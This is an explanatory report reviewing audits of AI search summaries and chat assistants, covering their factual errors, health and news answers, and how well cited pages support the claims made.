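GPT-4o with optional search reported the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive after his death. AI Overviews made a similar mistake about the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who died in July 2025. Late that year Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when Hogan had died. The summary read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death appeared directly beneath it.

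Google's index evidently contained the news, so the failure came after indexing. The model may have relied on training data from before July, or the system may have given it older pages that denied rumours about Hogan's health. Either way, an engine that always searches can still give an outdated answer.

#### Misread pages

Oumi also asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview answered that there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among its 165 members. Google's system selects passages from long pages, so the model may have received only a part of the list without Ma's name and answered as if that part were the whole list.

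Some of Oumi's 9% may be less harmful than a false date. The New York Times article counted everything outside the 91% as inaccurate, which may include summaries that failed to find the answer. SimpleQA grades responses separately, as "not attempted", if they neither give the reference answer nor contradict it.

#### True statements wrongly combined

A summary can combine true details into a false claim. When asked which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, AI Overviews found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the correct answer, the Little River. The Neuse does flow past Goldsboro, so the model probably put it on the wrong side of the town. Someone who opened the link would see the Neuse mentioned and might take that as confirmation.

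The model can also make a true statement too broad or too precise. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, one of the three graders, GPT-5.2, classed 60% to 66% of the unsupported claims as overstated because they exaggerated the scope or certainty of what was in the video. The other two graders found mostly added details, such as exact dates, that they could not trace to the video. Both kinds of error start from a relevant source.

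These differences affect how fast errors are likely to decline. Better models should misread fewer pages and combine facts more carefully. They will help less when the only available pages on a subject are wrong.

### Compared with what the searcher would have found

Comparing AI summaries with perfect answers doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. The Decoder criticized Oumi's test for leaving out this comparison. Web pages contain errors too, and people misread them.

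OpenAI's check of SimpleQA gives some idea of how well careful people do on the same kind of question. The third annotator made 13 real mistakes in 1,000 questions, or 1.3%, compared with roughly 5% for AI Overviews after the same adjustment for faulty questions and grading. Seven of the annotator's mistakes were incomplete answers, such as a year without the month, and the other six contradicted the source the annotator had cited.

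The comparison favours people because OpenAI kept only questions on which two annotators already agreed and paid the third to be careful. An ordinary searcher who glances at the first result would probably do worse.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with links in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*. They took 12,165 yes/no questions from the logs of a Chinese search engine and ran them on Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing between January and March 2026. For the links, they simulated a "lazy" user who accepts the first result that gives a clear yes or no. The table shows the answers this user would have got alongside those from each engine's AI summaries. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

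| Engine | Source | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | links | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% |
| Baidu | AI summary | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Bing China | links | 68.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% |
| Bing China | AI summary | 61.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Sogou | links | 61.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Sogou | AI summary | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% |

Summaries that gave a clear answer were right roughly 74% of the time, about as often as the links. But summaries gave clear answers less often, so they produced fewer right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. A reader who gets no clear answer from the summary may lose only a little time by scrolling down to the links, but one who gives up misses an answer that the links would probably have provided.

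The small differences in wrong answers are weak evidence. Three language models labelled the summaries and web pages as yes, no or uncertain. In a sample, they agreed with human labels on 86% of the summaries and 80% of the search results. The reference answers also came from a language model, which read one passage per question. Sogou's summaries covered only about two thirds of the questions, so its two rows describe different sets of questions.

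Accuracy of 74% is also less impressive than it sounds, because an engine that always answered yes would have scored 69%. When the right answer was no, the lazy user of the links was right only 32% to 45% of the time, and the summaries were right less than 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that pages supporting a claim are easier to find than pages explicitly denying it. Someone who turns a false belief into a search question therefore has a good chance of seeing it confirmed, with or without a summary.

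For Google, the known cases are mixed. Punwasi learned the truth about Hogan from the link below the incorrect summary. A searcher who opened the pages about Marley's museum would have found two dates and might have been left unsure instead of misinformed. Liu and colleagues' results may not apply to Google either, because the engines, the language and the available pages are different.

An experiment could settle the matter for Google. Researchers could again use Agarwal and Sen's browser extension to hide the summary from half of the participants, then give both groups the same questions and mark their written answers. Comparing the groups would show how much a summary helps people answer correctly, taking into account the errors they would have picked up from the links without it.

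## Errors in health and news answers

Oumi could test AI Overviews with SimpleQA because each SimpleQA question has one answer that doesn't change. Many health questions have different right answers for different people, and the right answer to a news question can change within a week, so an overall accuracy rate is a poor guide to how accurate the summaries are on either subject.

### The liver test summaries

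On 2 January 2026 The Guardian (2026) published an investigation into false and misleading health information in AI Overviews. One case was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a reprint of The Guardian's follow-up article, describes a summary that gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts told The Guardian that the ranges could be very different from what doctors consider normal.

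Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a health charity, had two further objections. A liver function test is a set of different blood tests, and the summary listed them in bold, so readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to their own test. The summary also didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, so someone who is seriously ill might feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment.

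By 11 January Google had removed the summary for this search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But The Guardian still got summaries by typing "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range", which abbreviate the test's name. Patients word this question in many ways, so removing the summary for two phrasings protects only some of them. Google said it was reviewing the new examples. It doesn't comment on individual removals.

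Google left up other summaries covered by the investigation, including some on cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". It argued that these summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Google's clinicians reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. The investigation is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how common such summaries are.

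### Correct for most people

Google's clinicians and the charity may both be right about the liver tests. Laboratories usually set a normal range to include about 95% of healthy people. A summary can copy that range correctly from a good website, but the range doesn't show how many sick people also fall within it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people look up their results, 5 of them have serious liver disease, and 2 of those 5 have normal results. About 90 of the 95 healthy people also have normal results, so 92 people see normal results and conclude that they are well. They are right 98% of the time, which would be an excellent score in an accuracy test, but the two who are wrong needed the appointment.

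A doctor would ask about symptoms, medicines and earlier results, while a search engine usually has only a few words from the user. The summary could still say that normal results don't rule out liver disease, which would help the two patients more than a general disclaimer.

Google's general disclaimer advises people to consult a professional and warns that AI responses may include mistakes. It appears only after the reader presses "Show more", below all the text and in a smaller, lighter font, according to a later Guardian article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google didn't deny this, but said that the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". Sonali Sharma, who researches medical AI at Stanford University, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the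 page reassures many people and so discourages them from opening the rest of the summary.

### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues measured how often AI Overviews advise people to see a professional. They took real Bing searches about babies and pregnancy that were worded as full questions, and selected up to 100 of each of six types, such as "when", "why" and "how to", for each topic. They also took 157 yes/no questions and wrote three versions of each: a neutral one, one asking whether something is safe, and one asking whether it is unsafe. They put the resulting 1,508 questions to Google from a New York address on 8 and 9 April 2025.

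Google showed an AI Overview for 1,272 of the questions and a featured snippet for 490. Two or three people, rather than a language model, coded each kind of judgment, which makes this one of the more careful audits of AI Overviews. Of the summaries, 96.6% fully addressed the question.

Only 11% of the summaries suggested consulting a medical professional, compared with 7% of the featured snippets. Hu and colleagues find this concerning, though they accept that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. For example, a parent who asks how long baby acne lasts may not need it. The rewritten yes/no questions are a better test because most of them asked directly whether something was safe. Only 13% to 21% of the summaries for these questions, depending on the wording, said it was important to consult a professional. These figures are hard to reconcile with Google's use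 of "frequently", although Google may have added more advice since April 2025.

#### When the two boxes disagree

Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 results pages, and the researchers checked whether the two agreed. They compared the full texts first, then only the parts Google had highlighted, since someone in a hurry may read only those.

| Kind of disagreement | Full texts | Highlighted parts |
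|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

Most of the disagreements were less alarming than the total suggests. Only about six of the 322 pairs of full texts were direct opposites. In one of the pairs with different numbers, one box gave "a few weeks or months" for baby acne to clear up and the other gave a few days to a couple of weeks. The researchers didn't compare the answers with medical guidelines, so the disagreements don't show which box was wrong, or how often both were.

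The examples are more useful than the total because several show answers that leave out a condition. One question was whether feta is unsafe in pregnancy. The AI Overview's answer was that it can be, while the snippet listed feta among the safe dairy foods. The danger comes from feta made with unpasteurised milk, which may contain *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Each answer is therefore true of some feta, but the snippet could harm a pregnant woman by leading her to eat the unpasteurised kind.

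In that case the AI Overview was the more cautious of the two. It was also better on ice cream, where it told pregnant women to look for pasteurised milk and avoid raw egg, while the snippet only compared ice cream with other sugary treats. The snippet warned that lunch meat isn't safe, but the AI Overview called it generally safe and then recommended heating it. A reader who stops after the first few words will miss that necessary advice.

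#### Summaries that Google hid

The code of the results pages also contained 157 summaries that Google had written but not displayed. Coders rated 16% of them as irrelevant to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible summaries, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google therefore seems to check summaries after the model writes them and remove some of the worst. This check probably didn't catch the liver summaries because nothing in them looked irrelevant or extreme.

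Asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" did not clearly change the answers. Hu and colleagues compared 118 questions for which all three wordings produced a summary, and found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the answer (p = 0.08). Their test treated the three matched wordings as unrelated questions, so it could have missed a modest effect. Wording did affect the answers to searches about conspiracy theories, perhaps because medical sites are more consistent about pregnancy than websites are about 15-minute cities.

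### Whose medical guidance a summary follows

Medical guidelines and laws differ between countries, so an answer can be right in one country and wrong in another. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) compared the sources of health summaries across 12 countries. They used the ten most searched queries in May 2026 on each of 12 subjects, including diabetes, depression, abortion and acupuncture. They ran the queries in English on Google for 11 countries, again in an Asian language for four of those countries, and in Chinese on Baidu for China. The 1,920 searches produced 11,944 citations.

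In the United States, YouTube was the most cited site, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the national public health agency (the CDC) and the World Health Organization. Many of the videos came from hospitals, which makes this less worrying. In Zha and Chang's list of the most cited channels across all the countries, hospital groups such as Mass General Brigham received about two thirds of the citations, but the list also includes The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel. On Baidu, the most cited site was Bohe, an independent medical information service, followed by several of Baidu's own platforms. Li and colleagues had also found that Baidu often cites its own sites.

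For searches in English, 48.2% of the sites cited in Australia were local, compared with 41.3% in the United Kingdom, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Searchers in India and Nigeria mostly got sources from American or international institutions. The exact figures are doubtful because a site counted as local only if its address ended in the country's code, such as .in for India. An Indian hospital with a .com address counted as foreign.

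The effect of language is better supported, since the same rule applies to both searches.

| Country | Local sites, search in English | Local sites, search in an Asian language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Zha and Chang say the second search was in each country's official language, but they translated the queries only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The Malaysian searches were therefore presumably in Chinese, not Malay. They suggest that searching in several languages could help people find local advice, but that would do little for Nigerians, whose official language is English.

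Local sources matter most for questions where the law varies, such as whether abortion is legal and until what point in pregnancy. Zha and Chang found fewer local sources for abortion than for cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their measure for that comparison also counted American and international institutions.

Google showed a summary for about 90% of searches on common conditions but about 42% of those on herbal medicine, acupuncture and cupping. Baidu summarised these forms of traditional Chinese medicine more often but cited only about one source in each summary. A language model rated Baidu's answers as more favourable to the treatments than Google's, and as giving clearer safety warnings. Zha and Chang didn't test whether either engine's answers were medically correct.

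### News questions put to chat assistants

For news, the broadest evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences' real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?".

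Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged accuracy (including quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue, for example, was one that could materially mislead the reader.

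They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The table shows the results for each assistant. The shares in all but the first two columns of figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations, where used | Context |
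|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total, mostly because of sourcing problems, but it made the fewest serious factual errors. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different source.

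The design of the test may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction like "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reports. Few ordinary users would give such an instruction, so the 45% figure is probably too high for everyday use. Excluding Gemini, the figure would be about 34%.

The raters also had an interest in the outcome because they worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using. Hiding the assistants' names couldn't stop the raters from being strict with all four. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Differences in language may explain part of that range, but the study doesn't report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. No one rated the broadcasters' own articles in the same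 way for comparison.

#### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its two sets of results give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, which probably hid some improvement. But the organisers of the second test had to choose the questions further in advance, so it included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants. This would have made the improvement look larger.

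The EBU (2025) and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed. The test covered versions such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants have since changed models, so their error rates could now be much lower.

### Dates, opinions and quotations

The exact error rates will probably change sooner than the kinds of error. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of answers on how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

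The earthquake question is hard because articles published on different days give different death tolls, most of which were correct when published. If the passages an engine selects don't include dates, the model may pick an old figure or treat an early forecast as a count. Several assistants cited an early estimate of 10,000 or more deaths without explaining that it was a forecast. Old pages can also displace new ones. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

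Outdated information from a model's training also causes errors. Weeks after Leo XIV became Pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named his predecessor, Francis, as the current Pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

AI summaries tend to omit whose opinion they are repeating. A news report may name a speaker once and then set out that person's views over several paragraphs, so a passage from the middle can read like fact. Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's view, given in an interview, that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Gemini instead misattributed an opinion, listing the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics although SVT had only reported the criticism. The first answer gives readers a one-sided view, and the second damages SVT's reputation for impartiality.

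Quotations are difficult because a summary normally rewords its sources. When Perplexity explained a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, it changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". That would be a fair paraphrase in an ordinary sentence, but Perplexity put it in quotation marks under the heading "Key Quotes". The same answer contained two other quotations, one attributed to the union and one to Birmingham City Council, that journalists who checked the answer couldn't find.

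Leaving out context can reverse the meaning of correct numbers. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Both 25 and 219 appear on the cited page, so checking for the numbers alone would not reveal the error.

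### Chat assistants and the results page

The 45% does not apply to AI Overviews. The EBU and BBC considered including them but found that Google showed no summary for most of their core questions, which fits how rarely summaries appeared for news in other studies. Google can show only links when a story is moving fast. The chat assistants, by contrast, refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test.

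Search users also see the ordinary links just below the summary, often with a headline that would show that an answer is outdated, as happened with Hulk Hogan. Chat assistant users have to open a source to find that out, and the journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points from 2025. Among respondents under 35, the share was 16%. Google's search is also becoming more like the chat assistants, as some searches now go straight to an AI interface. The EBU and BBC could not test Google's AI Mode because it was not yet available outside the United States.

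## Whether cited pages support the summary

Sourcing was the most common serious problem that journalists found when they rated AI assistants' answers to news questions. The term covers several faults. A claim may be false, the page linked beside it may not contain it even if it is true, or the page may contain it but only as a copy of someone else's work.

A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. One AI Overview from spring 2026 said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site. Xu and colleagues found no mention of AXS on any page the Overview cited, yet the claim may well be true. The summary with the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum did have support, because the Wikipedia page it linked to contained the same wrong year. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that in medicine, a genuine page that contains the claim may still be inadequate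 for the reader, for example because the research behind it is old or covered a different group of patients.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well links back up an answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need a source

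citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose a summary makes 10 checkable statements and has 12 links. If the links fully support 7 of the statements, recall is 7/10 = 0.70. If 9 of the 12 links support the statement they are attached to, precision is 9/12 = 0.75. Low recall means readers can't confirm much of the summary from its links, and low precision means many of the links they open don't support the statements they are attached to.

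An engine can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. A summary with ten statements and one accurate link has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. An engine that attached every page on the web to every statement would have high recall and very low precision.

Liu, Zhang and Liang counted every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Under their rules, if a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and each of its two links confirms one of them, both links count as supporting because together they cover the sentence. If one link confirms the whole sentence, a second link that confirms only half of it doesn't count.

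"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries each between late February and late March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people judged the answers. On average, the links fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the links supported the sentence they were attached to. The first measure was strict, because a sentence with two facts failed if the links confirmed only one.

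Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that some engines copied closely from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but left irrelevant sentences in the answers. The correlation is so strong that it presumably compares the averages of the four engines. With only four data points, it may not hold for other products.

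Two years later, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to medical answers. Its program, SourceCheckup, compared more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. For a GPT-4 model that could fetch documents, they did not fully support about 30% of single statements and nearly half of whole answers. Doctors who independently assessed the material reached similar results.

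The 50% to 90% range is a share of whole answers, although Xu and colleagues cite it as a share of statements. The same model looks much worse when answers are counted instead of statements, and the figures for AI Overviews also depend on which is counted.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues used the AI Overviews they had collected for trending searches in March and April 2026. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, first split each summary into single facts that could be understood on their own. A summary about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, including a separate one for almost every channel that would show it. The same model then received the claims and the full text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels.

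| Label | What it means | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | a cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | the pages support it only in broader terms | the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | the cited pages contradict each other | the film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 1.4% |
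| Incorrect | a cited page contradicts it | the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Omitted | no cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. Unsupported claims were usually ones that no cited page mentioned, which were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. In the median summary, the cited pages supported 93% of the claims. They supported every claim in 41.9% of the summaries and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

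These figures measure recall leniently, counting a claim as supported if any page in the summary's list contains it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page. Comparing the 89% of supported claims with the 51.5% from 2023 therefore doesn't show progress.

#### How far to trust the judge

Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked both steps by hand. In a sample of 100 summaries, 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed 273 facts, about one in six. No one knows how many of the missed facts were supported.

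For the second step, the students relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In both disagreements, the model had overstated the support. If these errors mean that 5% of the "clear" and "vague" claims had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%. But the model may only have labelled vague support as clear, which would change very little.

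The students agreed with every "omitted" label they checked, but this may be weaker evidence than it looks. They judged each claim against the pages the model had matched to it, and the model matches no pages to an omitted claim. Unless they also searched the cited pages, they could not have noticed a supporting passage the model had overlooked.

Other problems make the 11.0% too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, so a claim that came from YouTube would look unsupported. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in summaries that cited at least one such page. Xu and colleagues calculate that if those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That is too low even as a best case, because a claim that a YouTube video supports and another cited page contradicts would be "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported.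 Counting only the omitted claims in those summaries as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

Pages that change quickly cause a smaller distortion. Only 48% of the claims about climate had support, mostly because the category includes many weather searches. The crawler often fetched the cited forecast pages hours after Google had written the summary, and by then the temperatures had changed. Searches about school closings had the same problem.

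For trending searches in the United States, the share of unsupported claims was therefore probably somewhere between 7% and 15%.

### Why Oumi's figure is so much higher

The New York Times reported that 56% of the correct answers in Oumi's February 2026 test linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October 2025, when Google used an older model. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, in The Star's reprint of the article.

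Oumi's diagrams show that the two percentages are shares of all the answers, including the wrong ones. They come from only 158 questions that produced usable summaries in both rounds. Among the correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%. Even with so few questions, a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The full February sample had 1,609 summaries. Of the correct ones, 57% contained at least one claim that the sources did not support, and 39% of all the summaries were both correct and fully supported.

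The 11.0% and the 56% differ mainly because Xu and colleagues counted single claims and Oumi counted whole answers. An answer fails Oumi's test if just one of its claims lacks support. If a share u of all claims is unsupported and the failures are spread at random, the share of answers with n claims that contain at least one failure is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 0.11 and 13 claims, this gives 78%. The actual share in the trending-search data was lower, at 58%, because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same summaries. Oumi found almost exactly the same thing.

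| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| When | March to April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Searches | trending topics | obscure factual questions (SimpleQA) |
| Summaries checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Claims per summary | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Text compared with the claims | full pages, without social platforms | only the passages that the links point to |
| Unsupported claims | 11.0% | 33% |
| Summaries with at least one | 58% | 57% of the correct ones |

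The match in the last row is partly a coincidence. Oumi's summaries had far fewer claims each, so a third of those claims had to be unsupported for the share of imperfect answers to be the same. The rate per claim is three times as high in Oumi's test, and counting whole answers can't explain that difference.

The most likely explanation is that the teams checked the summaries against different text. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the summary with those passages only, so a claim counted as unsupported if its evidence was two paragraphs further down. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may use other parts of the page, or pages that Google does not list. Checking the full page shows whether the source contains the claim, while checking only the passage is closer to what a hurried reader does after clicking.

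Oumi also seems to have judged whole sentences, since the summaries it checked averaged only three claims each. One unsupported detail is enough to fail a sentence. Its questions were also harder, and pages about obscure facts may contain less detail.

The two judges also differed. Oumi used HallOumi++, a model it built and has not released. The model uses labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", but it is unclear from the account which of them counted as unsupported. Oumi checked the model's judgments by hand on 25 summaries and reports an error rate of about 3% at most, which is reassuring but based on very few cases. Another judge might have given a quite different figure, as happened in the audit of answers citing YouTube videos.

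Oumi suggests that cited pages supported the summaries less well under Gemini 3 because models that reason before answering make up more. The summaries may also have become longer, which would raise the share that aren't fully supported even if each claim were as likely to be supported as before. Oumi gives the number of claims only for the newer model, so its figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

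### Newer tests of other engines

In the largest recent audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and gave every question to every model with web search switched on. They then downloaded the cited pages, which gave them 761,495 citations they could check. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each citing sentence with its page and scored the match from 1 to 5.

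The sentence misrepresented its source, with a score of 1 or 2, in 30.6% of the citations, for a citation precision of about 69%. That is slightly below the 74.5% that human judges found for four engines in 2023. The questions, models and scoring rules all differ, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline, but it isn't evidence of improvement either.

How often models misrepresented their sources depended mostly on the company, with 88% of the variation between companies. Two of Anthropic's Claude models misrepresented their sources in about 13% of citations, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5 and 44.9% for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones from the same company.

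Reasoning did not make citations worse. xAI's reasoning and ordinary versions differed by at most about two percentage points. Perplexity's reasoning version cited half as many pages as its ordinary version and misrepresented 18.0% of them, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary version. These results count against Oumi's explanation for the decline under Gemini 3, though none of them come from AI Overviews.

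Small error rates add up when an answer has many citations. One Claude model failed in only 13.1% of its citations, but it used almost 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers misrepresented at least one source.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Seo and colleagues could download the pages for only 63% of the citations, and most of the failures were on forums. Most citations to the pages they retrieved were either fully supported or apparently made up. An incomplete download could also make a supported claim look made up. However, GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed well with those of three human annotators in samples of 200.

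#### Better sources do not guarantee better support

Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that source quality and support for claims are largely independent. They do not report a test of this, and their figures by subject show a possible weak link. In the five subjects with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies), the cited sites had above-average credibility scores. In shopping, technology and jobs, which had some of the least-supported claims, the cited sites scored below average. There are so few subjects that differences in the kinds of searches in each one could easily explain the pattern.

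Seo and colleagues provide better evidence, because they rated every citation on both its match with the text and whether the type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for instance, might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They found that 27.1% of the citations led to unsuitable sources. The published shares imply that about 6.6% of citations had both faults, compared with the 8.3% or so expected if the faults were unrelated. Answers misrepresented about 33% of the suitable sources and about 24% of the unsuitable ones.

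Models that chose good sources often misrepresented them. GPT-5 had the lowest share of unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented its sources. Claude Haiku was the most faithful to its sources, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. An engine that cited only hospitals and government agencies could still attribute claims to them that their pages don't contain.

The text of an answer doesn't show whether the cited pages support it. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about fish oil and vitamin A. Anthropic's models cited the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, and represented it correctly every time. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misrepresented the page.

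### Copies, dead links and machine-written pages

The best-known test of whether AI search tools find the original source is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025. The researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, choosing only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They pasted each excerpt into eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total.

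The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. In 200 responses, ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times, signaled uncertainty only 15 times, and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

Some tools identified the article but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though the two companies had a partnership. ChatGPT linked to a *USA Today* story on Yahoo News. A reader who opens such a link can still confirm the claim, so the link would count as a success in a test of recall or precision, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit.

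More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken URLs. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 led to error pages.

The 60% is not an error rate for ordinary searches, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. The researchers also ran each query only once, and asking for a web address may have led the models to produce one when they had none. The test does show that the models are weak at tracing text to its origin, which the old list of links did well.

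Invented links seem to have become rarer since then. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked the links in real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and in answers generated for the study, and classed only 1% to 2% as invented. Dead links are still common in some systems. In the Stack Exchange test, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the system, led to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached, and both Google models were above 14%. One answer about climate change cited the official American climate assessment at a government web address that had closed months earlier.

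A language model may also have written the cited page. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 cited pages through a detector, which labelled about 16% of them AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. But if a model wrote the page from other pages, a link to it adds little independent evidence.

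### Why citations fail

The audits of AI Overviews compare a summary only with its listed sources, so they can't show whether an unsupported claim came from a page that Google left off the list or from the model's training. Amani and colleagues could check claims against uncited pages too, because they had records of the pages each search returned. They analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of the four assistants, and sent 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to current models. Language models split the answers into claims and looked for evidence, and their judgments agreed with human ones 93% of the time.

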